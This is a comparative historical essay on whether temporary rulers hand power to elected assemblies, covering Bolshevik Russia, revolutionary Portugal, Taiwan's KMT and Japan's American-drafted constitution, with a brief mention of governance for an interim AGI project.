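Events over the next few months tested whether closing the assembly had moved power to another participatory institution, the soviets, which were supposedly a higher form of democracy. In the spring of 1918 rival socialist parties won elections to many city soviets, as the historian Vladimir Brovkin has shown, and the Bolsheviks dissolved several of these soviets. In June they expelled the SRs and the Mensheviks, a more moderate Marxist party, from the soviets' central executive committee. The Left SRs lost their place after an uprising in July.

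The anarchist Emma Goldman, who lived in Russia for almost two years, described the process in *My Further Disillusionment in Russia* (1924). The Bolsheviks could not abolish the soviets outright, because they had taken power in the soviets' name and would have lost prestige at home and abroad. Instead they gradually removed the soviets' powers but kept the name. They treated other independent bodies similarly. They made trade-union membership compulsory, which enlarged the unions but left them subservient to the state, and they turned the cooperatives that linked town and country into parts of the government.

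In March 1921 the sailors of Kronstadt, an island naval base near Petrograd, rebelled. They had been among the Bolsheviks' most loyal supporters in 1917. Their first demand was new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, with freedom to campaign beforehand. They did not ask for the old assembly back. Government troops crossed the ice and took the fortress on 18 March.

In the same days the party's tenth congress ordered members to dissolve any group that had a separate platform. A secret clause let the Central Committee expel its own members by a two-thirds vote. Trotsky later wrote that the leaders had regarded the ban on factions as an exceptional measure that would last only until the situation improved. But the ban had no end date, and Stalin used it, among other means, to remove his opponents, including Trotsky. Luxemburg had expected the suppression of other parties to leave a small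 group in charge. The ban also deprived members of that group of any lawful way to organise against whoever led it.

Goldman found the explanation in the methods. She thought it a great fallacy to separate aims from tactics, because the means people use become habits and then institutions, and change the aim until the two are identical. Violence, for example, began as an unavoidable part of the upheaval and became a custom. The state eventually honoured it, when a leading Bolshevik called the head of the secret police the saint of the revolution. Goldman concluded that the transition must already resemble the society it is meant to produce, and later movements made this a doctrine.

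This account explains how sincere people could end up so far from their promises. But Goldman also claimed that any other party in control of the state would have produced essentially the same result. We can't tell that from Russia alone, because the SRs never held the same power.

### Civil war or the party

Defenders of the Bolsheviks have usually blamed the civil war. It killed millions, foreign armies intervened against the Bolsheviks, and governments at war tend to centralise power even when they don't want a dictatorship. The war probably explains much of the severity of what followed.

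The civil war explains the timing less well. There was already fighting in the south when the assembly met, but large-scale war began only the following summer. Closing the assembly helped cause that war, since SR deputies who had lost their seats set up a rival government on the Volga in June and claimed the assembly's authority. The last large White army left Crimea in November 1920, and the ban on factions came four months later. The emergency had not ended, because the Bolsheviks still faced peasant revolts and hunger, but victory over their main enemies did not lead them to loosen control.

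Other critics blame the party's form, but the Bolsheviks became far more obedient after they took power than they had been before. Lenin had called since 1902 for a disciplined organisation of professional revolutionaries, which can easily look like a future dictatorship, yet the Bolsheviks argued constantly in 1917. Their leaders outvoted Lenin over postponing the election, five of them resigned from the Central Committee that November because they wanted a government of all the socialist parties, and Lenin rebuked some in his theses for taking the assembly's formal rights too seriously.

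Lenin's idea of a majority is perhaps a better explanation than either. In his article on the returns, he mocked socialists who thought that a party must win a majority before taking power. He argued that the working class should seize the state first and then use it to win the majority's sympathy. A party that believes this has no reason to give way when it loses an election, because it can always say that the majority has yet to be won over. But this belief did not make the closure inevitable. Several of Lenin's colleagues seem not to have shared it fully, and the party could act on it only because nobody near Petrograd was able to stop it.

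### Portugal's twelve months

On 25 April 1974 about two hundred junior officers, who called themselves the Armed Forces Movement, overthrew the government of Marcello Caetano and ended 48 years of dictatorship (*From revolution to democracy in Portugal*, 2012). Their programme committed them to a constituent assembly within twelve months, elected by universal, direct and secret ballot (Rezola, *O Movimento das Forças Armadas e a Assembleia Constituinte na Revolução Portuguesa*, 2012). In the meantime a military junta and a civilian government would govern together, and the Movement itself would have no role.

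One of those involved, Martins Guerreiro, said the point was to leave no doubt that they were creating a democracy and not replacing one dictatorship with another. They did not want General António de Spínola, who became president, to rule as he liked. A coup had led to dictatorship in Portugal before. According to *25 de abril de 1974*, the officers who took power in 1926 had no plan beyond order and efficient administration. The civilian António Salazar designed the regime that followed, with himself at its head.

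Spínola's side made the first attempt to move the date. In July 1974 his prime minister proposed electing a president that October and putting off the assembly until November 1976. The officers saw this as a palace coup and defeated it, and Spínola resigned in September after another failed attempt to strengthen his position. But as Rezola shows, the struggle changed the Movement, which gave up the idea of handing over power quickly and began to act as guardian of the programme, and soon as a centre of power in its own right.

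The Communist Party and some groups further left were next to press for delay, arguing that the people were politically inexperienced and that Spínola had cost the revolution several months. Their argument resembled Lenin's reason for wanting to postpone the Russian vote. Rui Machete, of the centre-right Popular Democratic Party, replied that one could discuss March or October on technical grounds, but that the country could not do without a date, and the programme already contained one.

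Some politicians also wanted the Movement to appoint between 10 and 20 percent of the deputies. The officers declined in December 1974, because a military group voting in the assembly would have become one more party. After supporters of Spínola attempted a coup on 11 March 1975, the Movement instead secured its position by setting up a Council of the Revolution at the top of the state, with the power to make constitutional law and oversee the government. On 11 April, two weeks before the election, the main parties signed a pact with the Movement. Under the pact, the council would lead the country through a transition and have a place in the constitution, whoever won. Many people later believed the parties signed because they feared there would otherwise be no election.

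### An assembly under siege

Portugal voted on 25 April 1975, the last day the programme allowed. Turnout was 91.2 percent according to Rezola, and almost 92 percent according to the political scientist António Costa Pinto, interviewed in Ferreira's *As eleições de 1975 foram realizadas num clima de grande mobilização antiautoritária* (2025). Electoral Geography's *Portugal. Legislative Election 1975* gives the Socialists 37.9 percent of the vote, the Popular Democrats 26.4, the Communists 12.5, the conservative Democratic and Social Centre (CDS) 7.6, and the Portuguese Democratic Movement, which many people regarded as a Communist front, 4.1. Some radical officers had suggested that undecided voters cast blank ballots, but only about 7 percent of ballots were blank or spoiled.

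The election result was a defeat for the officers who were then dominant, although none of them had stood for election. Vasco Gonçalves, the prime minister and a general close to the Communists, told the council in May that he would prefer to delay the assembly's opening until a dispute with the Socialists was over. It opened on 2 June anyway. The council sent eight officers to observe it, with no right to intervene, and they seem to have done very little.

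The greater danger came on 8 July, when an assembly of the Movement approved a plan for an alliance between the people and the armed forces. Local meetings would elect delegates by a show of hands, those delegates would elect others, and the fourth or fifth stage would produce a national popular assembly. The council would be the highest authority in the country. If the officers had carried out the plan, Portugal would have had a system of soviets under military supervision, and the elected deputies would have had no role.

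The Socialist deputy Mário Sottomayor Cardia attacked the plan with the officers' own documents. The April pact promised a parliament elected by direct and secret vote, and gave the council no such supremacy. The parties had perhaps signed the pact under threat, but it was now useful to them because it also limited those who had imposed it. The Communists accused the deputies of breaking the pact by debating current politics when their only job was to write a constitution. They had a point, since the deputies spent many hours on such debates.

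The assembly needed military support as well as documents to survive. On 7 August nine prominent officers, including members of the council, published a rival plan for a gradual, democratic road to socialism, and many other officers supported them. Rezola describes an informal alliance between these moderates and the Socialists. The parties, which already had the votes, now had support from soldiers, and the moderate officers could say they were defending what the country had chosen. In September they forced Gonçalves out.

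The deputies were still not safe. On 12 November striking building workers surrounded the parliament in Lisbon and held them inside for 36 hours. Some members of the council followed events from the presidential palace but lacked the quorum to decide anything. Socialist leaders and moderate officers then discussed moving the assembly to Porto, probably because the Communists had much less support in the north. They had won 39 percent of the vote in the southern district of Beja but less than 4 percent in Braga, in the north. The Communist leader Álvaro Cunhal claimed, in *A Constituição, consagração das vitórias da Revolução*, that the real purpose was to give a military coup from the north a democratic cover. The deputies never moved, though many people feared a civil war. Such a retreat could have ended as the Russian SRs' government on the Volga did.

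On 25 November paratroopers and other radical units rebelled around Lisbon, and the moderates defeated them. Rato (2000), in *As Forças Armadas e a Democracia Portuguesa, 1974-1982*, describes the victors as one section of the armed forces closely allied with the democratic parties. How far the Communists were involved is still disputed.

### The veto that ran out

The victors renegotiated the first pact, though they could have used the occasion to rule alone. The second pact, of February 1976, let voters choose the president directly, whereas the first had given the officers a share in the choice. It also kept the Council of the Revolution but reduced its powers. The assembly approved the constitution on 2 April 1976, and only the fifteen CDS deputies voted against it, because they thought it tied the country to socialism. General António Ramalho Eanes, who had directed the operations of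 25 November, won the presidential election in June with the support of the main non-Communist parties.

The council still made the laws on military matters, advised the president and could block ordinary laws that it judged unconstitutional. In 1980 it repeatedly stopped an elected centre-right government from reopening banking to private companies. Elected politicians were therefore not fully in charge, and a handover on these terms could have stayed incomplete for decades.

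But the constitution also provided a way to end the arrangement. After the first parliamentary term ended in 1980, two thirds of the deputies could amend it without the council's agreement. The 1982 revision abolished the council and gave the review of laws to a constitutional court, and the officers complied. By then the CDS had governed in two different coalitions under the constitution it had opposed, and it voted for the revision. Its acceptance is some evidence of the settlement's legitimacy because the party had been free to campaign against the settlement and had helped to change it.

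### What made the difference

A fixed election date was not enough to protect an elected assembly. The Bolsheviks kept to the election date they inherited. In Portugal, the twelve-month limit made it harder for Spínola, and later the Communists, to delay the vote, because they would have had to break a published promise. But the deadline applied only to the election, so it gave the deputies no protection in the summer of 1975.

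By then the division among the soldiers mattered much more. The Russian army was divided too, but most of the troops who could reach the assembly supported the party that wanted to close it, whereas in Lisbon both sides had troops. This fits the pressure version of the claim. But the division in the Portuguese army was partly a product of the election, because the result encouraged the Socialists and Popular Democrats to stand up to the military and gave moderate officers a cause and an ally. An election can therefore help create the opposition that later protects its result.

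The Portuguese parties also had help from abroad. Exiles had founded the Socialist Party in West Germany in 1973, and the German Social Democrats continued to support it. IDEES's *Campaigning on a blank slate* judges the Socialist campaign the most professional and the best funded. The Soviet Union helped the Communists, who held 3,041 rallies and election meetings but won only a third as many votes as the Socialists. Foreign support may have done more to keep the Socialists organised through 1975 than to win them the election. The SRs had no comparable patron when the Bolsheviks closed the assembly.

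The two countries' military situations also differed. Russia was losing a world war and sliding into a civil one, while Portugal was withdrawing from its colonial wars and no foreign army threatened it. There is no way to tell whether Portuguese officers would have closed their assembly too if they had been fighting for survival.

The Portuguese officers' early beliefs were a poor guide to what they would want once they had power. Unlike Lenin, who had always ranked the soviets above a parliament, they had made an elected assembly one of their main aims. But fifteen months after the coup, many of them were backing a plan that would have made the assembly irrelevant. Their written programme was more useful, because opponents could quote it against them.

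The Portuguese officers also had less to lose in an election. The pacts guaranteed them a role whatever the voters did, which made it easier for them to tolerate an assembly they did not control. The Bolsheviks had no such guarantee and sought none. They demanded that the assembly accept their rule in full, which left nothing to negotiate. Goldman might add that Portugal's interim period already contained much of what it was supposed to lead to, since rival parties could organise, publish and criticise the government almost from the first day. That is a fair point in favour of her view of means and ends, but the period began with a military coup, and she would hardly have expected an army to end it by submitting to a parliament.

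All these differences favoured Portugal, so two cases cannot show how much each contributed. They can refute claims that a condition always guarantees a handover or always prevents one. Russia had a public promise, a date and a largely free election, but no handover followed. Portugal had a seizure of power, a pact signed under pressure and a council of officers above the elected deputies, yet power passed to civilians. This counts against the impossibility version, provided the council counts as a holder. From March 1975 the council stood at the top of the state and nobody openly challenged it, but by August it was so divided that a defender of that version could say it never had unilateral control for long. The two cases also don't show that a divided army is generally good for democracy. Spain's army split in 1936, which led to three years of civil war and then a dictatorship that lasted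 until 1975.

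## Taiwan: a one-party state that promised democracy after a period of tutelage

The Kuomintang (KMT), or Chinese Nationalist Party, planned a longer interim than the Portuguese officers' twelve months and had a theory to justify it. Its founder, Sun Yat-sen, taught that a revolutionary party should first rule alone, then train the people to govern themselves, and finally hand power to them. The KMT took over the government of China in 1928, fled to Taiwan in 1949 and held the first full parliamentary election there in 1992.

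### Sun's three stages

The Chinese republic, founded in 1912, had collapsed by 1918. President Yuan Shikai had ruled as a dictator, and after his death in 1916 military commanders divided the country among themselves. In *Selections from A Program of National Reconstruction*, Sun (1918) argued that the revolutionaries had destroyed the monarchy but built nothing to replace it, and proposed building a replacement in three stages.

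In the first stage, the revolutionary army would overthrow the old order under martial law. The second stage, political tutelage, would begin in each district as soon as the fighting there stopped. The revolutionary government would issue a provisional constitution that defined the citizens' rights and its own powers, and after three years the people of the district would elect their officials. Six years after the whole country became stable, each self-governing district would send one representative to a National Assembly, which would adopt a permanent constitution. Once China had an elected president and assembly, the revolutionary government would hand over its power, and the third stage, constitutional government, would begin.

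Sun granted that the Chinese people lacked political knowledge after thousands of years of monarchy, but he rejected the conclusion of Yuan's supporters that they were unfit for a republic. Nobody keeps a boy out of school because he cannot read yet, he argued, and China needed a republic "just as a boy needs school", with the revolutionary government as the teacher. Unlike a schoolteacher, however, this government would lose its position when its pupil graduated. It would also decide when that happened, because the six years began only once the country was stable. This makes Sun's plan an unusually clear case of the commitment problem. In a shorter programme of 1924, Sun replaced the fixed periods with conditions such as a finished census, a police force and roads.

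He was then rebuilding his party with advisers from the Comintern, Moscow's organisation for foreign communist parties. *Democratizing Transition in Taiwan* (Chou and Nathan, 1987) describes the result as a Leninist party in most respects. It chose its members selectively, took decisions in a central committee, put political officers in the army, controlled state appointments and tolerated no real opposition. But the KMT presented itself as a moral and technical elite that would gradually introduce constitutional democracy, not as the leader of one class against another. So, unlike Lenin, it had no doctrine that ranked something else above an elected parliament.

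After Sun died in 1925, Chiang Kai-shek became the party's dominant leader. In 1929 the KMT announced that tutelage had begun and would last six years. A decree that April forbade any person or organisation to violate another's liberty or property illegally, but the scholar Hu Shih protested that China still had no law to limit the government's powers. Two years later Chiang proposed a provisional constitution. Hu Hanmin, the head of the legislature, opposed it by appealing to Sun's teaching, although Sun's text of 1918 had called for one. Wang explains that Hu Hanmin suspected Chiang of wanting it to legitimise his own power. Chiang put Hu Hanmin under house arrest. The six years ended in 1935 without a handover, and in 1937 Japan invaded.

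### Forty years of temporary measures

While the KMT still ruled the mainland, Time reported that Chiang had told the party's leaders in a speech that one-party rule was nearly over and that it was time for Sun's third step. A National Assembly adopted a constitution in December 1946, and it took effect a year later. Its preamble invoked Sun's teachings. Under the constitution, members of the Legislative Yuan, the parliament, served three-year terms. The National Assembly elected the president and could amend the constitution, and its members served six-year terms.

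Tutelage had ended on paper, but the KMT was fighting a civil war against the Communists. In 1948 the new National Assembly passed Temporary Provisions that let the president bypass parts of the constitution until the rebellion was over. The government imposed martial law on Taiwan in May 1949 and moved there that December, after losing the mainland.

Taiwan had been a Japanese colony from 1895 to 1945, so most of its people had played no part in the KMT's revolution or civil war. In 1947, KMT troops killed thousands of them after an uprising. About 85 percent of the population counted as Taiwanese, but mainlanders held the highest posts. The party commanded the army, the police and the legislature, and no organised rival remained on the island. The KMT relied on the United States for protection, but at home it had about as much unilateral control as any holder of power in this history.

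Sun had justified one-party control by saying that the people needed training. On Taiwan, the KMT instead justified its ban on new parties as a temporary measure for the civil war. It also claimed to govern all of China, so it maintained that national legislators could not face re-election until mainland voters could take part. When the legislators' terms ran out in 1951, the president and the legislature extended them a year at a time until 1954, when the cabinet asked the constitutional court for a lasting solution. The court ruled in the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 31* (1954) that a "severe calamity" had made elections impossible and that the members should stay in office until successors were elected. According to Taiwan Today, a government magazine, a 1972 amendment kept them in office until elections were held across all of China. A full national election therefore had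 to wait until the party retook the mainland, which it had no prospect of doing.

According to Chou and Nathan's figures, the Legislative Yuan had 323 members by 1986. Mainland voters had elected 222 of them in the late 1940s, Taiwan's voters had elected 74, and the president had chosen 27 from Chinese communities overseas. The average age was 71. About 14 members had died each year since 1981, and at that rate the members elected on the mainland would have kept their majority until the mid-1990s.

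### From local elections to a lost presidency

The KMT allowed elections below the national level from 1950, and voters chose the provincial assembly directly from 1954. According to a Queen's University overview of these elections, nearly every adult could vote, although the government at first restricted and tampered with the contests. Independent candidates could win local office as long as they did not organise.

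Lei Chen, the publisher of the magazine *Free China*, tested that limit in 1960. The magazine had objected when Chiang sought a third term, which the constitution forbade, but the National Assembly amended the Temporary Provisions to allow it. Lei and several local politicians then tried to found an opposition party. The government arrested him that September and sentenced him to ten years in prison for failing to report communists and spreading their propaganda (Ketagalan Media, 2017), and the party dissolved.

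Chou and Nathan date the rise of a real opposition from 1977, when independents won 22 provincial assembly seats and the top office in four cities or counties. The independents began to campaign together as the *tangwai*, meaning "outside the party". In December 1979, a tangwai demonstration in the city of Kaohsiung ended in a clash with police, and the government arrested more than sixty people. The tangwai and other independents still won about 30 percent of the vote in the elections of the early 1980s, while the KMT won about 70 percent.

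On 28 September 1986 tangwai politicians met in the Grand Hotel in Taipei and declared the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) established. Forming the party was illegal, but Chiang Ching-kuo, who had succeeded his father as the island's ruler, chose not to arrest the founders. Chou and Nathan observe that no Leninist-style government had previously tolerated the formation of a significant opposition party. Chiang lifted martial law in July 1987 and died six months later, and Lee Teng-hui, who was Taiwanese, became president.

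The old legislators were still in office. In March 1990, as the National Assembly prepared to elect Lee to a full term, thousands of students occupied a square in Taipei. They demanded an end to the assembly and the Temporary Provisions, and a timetable for reform. Lee received their representatives and promised a national conference. In June the constitutional court ruled in *J.Y. Interpretation No. 261* (Judicial Yuan, 1990) that legislators who had never faced re-election must leave office by 31 December 1991.

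They left. The National Assembly repealed the Temporary Provisions in 1991, and at the end of 1992 Taiwan's voters elected the whole Legislative Yuan for the first time. The KMT won with 53 percent of the vote to the DPP's 31. Lee won the first direct presidential election in 1996 with 54 percent. In 2000 a former KMT politician ran as an independent and split the party's vote, and Chen Shui-bian of the DPP became president with 39 percent. The KMT gave up the office, though it still had a majority in the legislature, and it won the presidency back in 2008.

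### Why a party that could have stayed in power gave way

The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong regard Taiwan as the clearest example of a ruling party that conceded democracy because it was strong. Unlike generals, who have to leave office when they allow democracy, a party can hold free elections and win them. In their phrase, such a party concedes to thrive. *Conceding and Thriving* (Slater and Wong, 2012) sets out three conditions for this. The party needs strengths that will survive a fair election, such as a record of rapid growth and a middle class wary of untried challengers. It needs a clear signal that its power has passed its peak, which may come from an election, an economic crisis, protests or a foreign patron. And it needs a leader who judges that reform is the safer way to stay in government. Slater and Wong call the moment when all three conditions hold the "bittersweet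 spot". A party that waits too long may have to choose between defeat and repression.

Slater and Wong write in their 2022 book, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022), that the KMT conceded because there was "no real threat to the party's political dominance". The elections of the next decade support this explanation. The KMT won every national contest until 2000, and it has remained one of Taiwan's two main parties.

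The signal is harder to find. Slater and Wong point to electoral losses in the early 1980s, but Chou and Nathan report that the KMT's share hardly changed in those years and that the tangwai did rather badly in 1983. The real electoral shock came in 1977, and two years later the government was putting opposition leaders on trial. Other events fit the date better. In 1984 the head of military intelligence had Henry Liu, a writer and American citizen, murdered in the United States. The next year, a credit cooperative with ties to KMT politicians collapsed, and two ministers resigned.

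The theory is also hard to refute. A review that shares the title of the book, *From Development to Democracy* (2023), argues that the meanings of strength and weakness seem to shift. Under the theory, Singapore's ruling party has not conceded because it is too strong to need to, and China's did not in 1989 because it judged itself too weak. In 2012 Slater and Wong thought Singapore was ideally placed to concede and thrive. Ten years later their book still listed it among the regimes that avoid democracy.

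A further reason for caution is that the KMT liked this explanation. The party was about to ask for votes and had good reason to present its concessions as voluntary. According to the same review, it flew the political scientist Samuel Huntington to Taipei first class in January 1989 and gave him a red-carpet welcome. Huntington classed Taiwan as a "transformation", in which those in power take the lead. In *Political Change on Taiwan*, Leng and Lin (1993) note that the KMT would agree.

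Cheng's *Democratizing the Quasi-Leninist Regime in Taiwan* (1989) gives the opposition much more credit, for setting the agenda, moving the bargaining to new arenas and giving KMT reformers a reason to act. Cheng and Haggard (1990) call the events of 1986 a "tacit negotiation". Chou and Nathan report that Chiang Ching-kuo told KMT officials in 1978 to start meeting tangwai politicians, and that the meetings stopped after the tangwai's poor showing in 1983. This suggests that the KMT talked to its opponents when they had something to bargain with. The tangwai founded their party in 1986 without waiting for permission, so Chiang had to choose between accepting it and arresting popular politicians in front of foreign reporters.

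Foreign pressure also mattered, though less directly than people often suppose. Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and American recognition in 1979, but the Kaohsiung arrests still followed within the year. American support was most generous in the 1950s, when the KMT was harshest, so dependence on a democratic patron does not by itself produce democracy. Losing recognition did make the KMT's claim to govern all China look absurd, and that claim was the official reason for keeping the old legislators. The government also needed goodwill in Washington more than before. The United States was buying 48 percent of Taiwan's exports in 1985, and Liu's murder had badly damaged the KMT's reputation there.

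Economic growth had produced a large, educated middle class by then. *Political Development in 20th-Century Taiwan* (Chu and Lin, 2001) argues that the state's success in modernising society gave it legitimacy but also led to its eventual downfall. Growth probably explains why the KMT could expect to win a fair election and why more people wanted one, but Singapore was richer and did not democratise.

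None of these pressures forced Chiang to reform in 1986. He was 76 and diabetic, no successor could hold the party, army and security services together as he did, and many in the party opposed reform. Chou and Nathan credit him with both the initiative and the power to carry it through. A different leader might have held on for another decade, though doing so would have become harder. The case fits the strictest reading of the pressure version poorly, because nobody was in a position to overthrow the KMT. But the party was still under pressure, since voters, trading partners and a foreign protector could all make its position worse, and Chiang could see that they might. On Slater and Wong's own account, a holder of power that expected no decline would have no reason to concede.

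### What the promise was worth

For most of the time that the promise of democracy stood, the KMT used it to excuse one-party rule, which it called a stage on the way to democracy. The party first justified the delay by saying that the people were unready, and later by saying that there was a war on. It could change its reason without loosening its control, which suggests that neither reason was what kept it in power. By the 1960s the Taiwanese had been voting in local elections for years, but the KMT still did not allow them full democracy.

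Even so, Chou and Nathan count the party's commitment to constitutional democracy among three long-term causes of the reform, along with social change and the opposition's growing appeal. Because the KMT called its restrictions temporary, it put them in provisions attached to the constitution and left the articles on elections in place. Reformers could therefore demand that the government obey its own constitution, as Lei's magazine did in 1960 and the students did in 1990. The party also held local elections, partly to show progress along Sun's path, and these gave its opponents offices, experience and a following.

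The two court rulings show how far such a text can limit those in power. In 1954 the justices found that the emergency excused the lack of elections. In 1990, applying the same articles on terms of office, they found that periodic elections were indispensable and that the earlier ruling was never meant to let anyone stay indefinitely. Their reasoning does not mention the students, but the court received the legislature's request for a ruling the month after the protest. The articles had been available for 36 years, and the court began to enforce them once the opposition was legal, the president wanted the old members gone and the claim to the mainland had lost its force. A later Judicial Yuan ruling held that representative democracy loses its legitimacy if elections lapse without just cause, but it still treated the 1954 decision as the guide to what counts as just cause.

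Opponents mostly used the constitution's fixed terms, and hardly ever the doctrine of tutelage, which had no date they could enforce. The doctrine was more useful to the KMT itself. Lee and Chiang could tell reluctant colleagues that they were completing Sun's plan, which must have been easier to accept than surrender to the DPP. Such a claim was not essential to democratization, since Indonesia's ruling party could not make one and, as Slater and Wong point out, still conceded free elections in 1999.

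The people the KMT had excluded also came to use its constitution, although an assembly on the mainland had written it when most of them had no say. The DPP campaigned and governed under it and helped amend it. In 2005 those amendments abolished the National Assembly, the body that was to adopt China's permanent constitution under Sun's plan.

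## Japan: a constitution drafted by an occupying army

Japan's constitution, like Taiwan's, began with outsiders. American officers drafted it in secret in February 1946. It is the standard example of an imposed constitution, meaning one whose content or adoption an outside power largely dictated. It took effect in May 1947, and the Japanese have never amended it.

In the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945, which set the terms for Japan's surrender, the Allies demanded democracy and basic rights. They promised to withdraw their occupying forces once Japan had achieved these aims and its people had freely chosen a government, as the staff of the Allied general headquarters (GHQ) recalled in *Comments on the Document "Gist of the Revision of the Constitution"* (1946). The Allies set no date for withdrawal and would judge when Japan had met the conditions. Until then, the supreme commander, General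 Douglas MacArthur, could overrule the Japanese cabinet, which continued to govern under him.

### The Japanese drafts

The Meiji Constitution of 1889, then still in force, had created a parliament (the Diet) and independent courts but placed sovereignty in the emperor alone (Japan Society, *The Meiji Constitution*). In October 1945 GHQ suggested that the government make it more liberal. The cabinet set up a committee under a minister, Joji Matsumoto, which at first meant only to study the question. On 1 February 1946 the Mainichi Shimbun newspaper printed one of the committee's drafts and criticised it as too conservative. The draft's opening articles made Japan a monarchy in which the emperor still exercised the rights of sovereignty (*Constitutional Investigation Committee Provisional Draft Published in the Mainichi Shimbun*, 1946).

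Private citizens had gone much further. On 26 December 1945, the Constitution Investigation Association published an outline that made the people sovereign and limited the emperor to ceremonies. According to the National Diet Library's *Part 2 Creation of Various Proposals to Reform the Constitution*, the outline also provided for equality of the sexes and a right to a decent minimum standard of living.

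Two weeks later an American officer, Milo Rowell, went through the outline almost section by section. In GHQ's *Comments on Constitutional Revision proposed by Private Group* (1946), he called it "democratic and acceptable" but wanted more protection against the police, who often held people for months without charge. He also wanted courts to be able to strike down laws. According to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries*, it was clear after Rowell's memo came to light in 1959 that the association's work had greatly influenced the American draft. Some of the principles the Americans dictated to the cabinet were therefore Japanese proposals, but the people who made them held no office, and the Americans decided which of their ideas to keep.

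### Nine days in February

MacArthur had reason to hurry because the Far Eastern Commission, a body of Allied governments with authority over constitutional reform in Japan, was due to start work on 26 February. Courtney Whitney, who ran GHQ's Government Section, told MacArthur that he was free to act until the commission set a policy. MacArthur gave Whitney a few essential points on 3 February, and eight committees of Whitney's staff began drafting the next day. They finished a draft of 92 articles on 12 February. The National Diet Library records that MacArthur made them remove a provision that would have barred future amendments from reducing the rights in the text.

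The Japanese government knew nothing of this, and on 8 February Matsumoto submitted his own outline. Five days later Whitney and three other officers visited Matsumoto and the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida. According to GHQ's *Record of Events on 13 February 1946* (1946), Whitney told them that the outline was "wholly unacceptable", gave them the American draft and waited in the garden while they read it. Hiroshima had been bombed six months earlier, and when a Japanese aide came out to join him, Whitney remarked, "We are out here enjoying the warmth of atomic energy."

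Back indoors, Whitney told the ministers that MacArthur had been defending the emperor against Allied demands to investigate him as a war criminal, but was "not omnipotent". Whitney said that accepting the draft would make the emperor practically unassailable, and that it was also the conservatives' last chance to stay in power. He added that MacArthur did not require them to adopt the draft, but that if they refused, MacArthur would put it before the people himself.

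This was an odd threat for an army to make, because it could frighten the ministers only if they expected the public to side with the Americans. It also offered the public less choice than it seemed to, because Whitney said the people would be free to choose a constitution without these principles, but also that these principles were the ones the Allies were willing to accept.

The cabinet gave in on 22 February. Its officials took a Japanese version to GHQ on 4 March, and the two sides worked through the night on a final text. The government published it as its own on 6 March. The announcement surprised Washington and angered the Far Eastern Commission, which could see that GHQ had been deeply involved, according to the National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government*.

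### What the Diet changed

The commission asked MacArthur to postpone the general election of 10 April 1946 because voters would have little time to consider the draft. He refused. Women voted for the first time, and the new House of Representatives then debated the constitution alongside the unelected House of Peers.

Whitney had told the ministers that only the basic principles were fixed. These included popular sovereignty, a purely symbolic emperor and the renunciation of war. Matsumoto had objected to the single chamber in the American draft, arguing that a second chamber would steady policy when power changed hands. The final text has two chambers, both elected.

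Members of the House of Representatives negotiated further changes in 13 closed meetings that summer. The National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* lists the main ones. They added the right to life, which the private draft and the Socialist Party had both proposed, and required the prime minister and most other ministers to be members of the Diet. They also gave people acquitted after detention a right to compensation. Rowell had wanted to delete a similar clause from the private draft because he thought it would encourage the police to extract confessions. Finally, they added a phrase to Article 9, which renounces war and bars Japan from maintaining armed forces. Advocates of rearmament later used the phrase to argue that forces for self-defence are allowed.

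But some of the amendments the Diet passed came from outside it. GHQ asked for the rule that ministers must be civilians, and the guarantee of universal suffrage and the clearer wording on popular sovereignty also followed demands by the Far Eastern Commission. The House of Representatives approved the bill by 421 votes to 8 in August, and only five members voted against the final version in October, according to the National Diet Library's *Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet*. These margins are weak evidence of what the members would have done without an occupying army, though the compensation clause suggests they had some freedom on matters the Americans did not consider essential.

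### Two chances to change it

The constitution took effect on 3 May 1947, but MacArthur could still overrule the government. In October 1946 the Allies' Far Eastern Commission had already decided that it and the Diet should review the constitution between one and two years after it took effect. In January 1947 MacArthur told Yoshida, by then prime minister, that the Japanese could amend it if necessary. Yoshida replied that he had "carefully noted the contents", according to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 5 Enactment of the Constitution of Japan*. MacArthur also suggested a possible referendum, but the government declined. Yoshida explained that the public was "diametrically opposed" to revising the new constitution, the legal scholar David Law reports in *Three Popular Misconceptions About the Japanese Constitution*.

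The review resembles the binding renegotiation that Forethought recommends for an interim AGI project, except that the Japanese could ignore it without consequence. They proposed no amendments. Yoshida's conservatives had accepted the text unwillingly and might have been expected to propose changes, so the fact that they didn't is some evidence that the constitution was popular. A vote would have been stronger evidence, and the commission did not announce the review to the public until March 1948.

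The second chance came when the occupation ended on 28 April 1952. Marshall Green, a diplomat on the Japan desk in Washington, recalled in an oral history for ADST, an American diplomatic archive, that officials had expected it to last two or three years. When it dragged on, planners wanted to normalise relations quickly to avoid resentment. By 1950 the United States feared communism in Asia more than a rearmed Japan, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Forty-nine nations signed a peace treaty in September 1951. The United States kept military bases in Japan after the occupation. It also governed Okinawa until 1972, which left Okinawans without the constitution's protection for another twenty years.

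For the rest of Japan, no foreign official could now block an amendment. Under Article 96, an amendment needs the support of two thirds of all members of each house, then a majority of the votes cast in a referendum. This was a real handover that the Japanese had no means of forcing, which counts against the strictest form of the pressure version. The United States did have its own reasons to leave, since it wanted a willing ally and a resentful Japan would have been a poor one.

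### Imposed on whom?

Japanese conservatives have always objected to the constitution's origin. Mori (2017), a Japanese legal scholar, finds a contradiction in a constitution that brought democracy to Japan but did not come from its people. Mori adds that conservatives do not recognise it as theirs, though they have had to follow it for decades. *Legislative Process*, a guide to how the constitution came about, reports that critics also doubt whether the public and the Diet really approved it, because the occupiers restricted free speech.

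The new constitution was formally an amendment to the Meiji Constitution, and it is hard to see how the emperor's own constitution could authorise an end to his sovereignty. The constitutional lawyer Toshiyoshi Miyazawa, who had helped to write up Matsumoto's outline, argued in 1946 that a legal revolution had taken place the previous August. On his account, Japan had made its people sovereign by accepting the Potsdam Declaration, so they were entitled to adopt a new constitution. This theory solves the legal problem, but nobody had consulted the people in August 1945 either.

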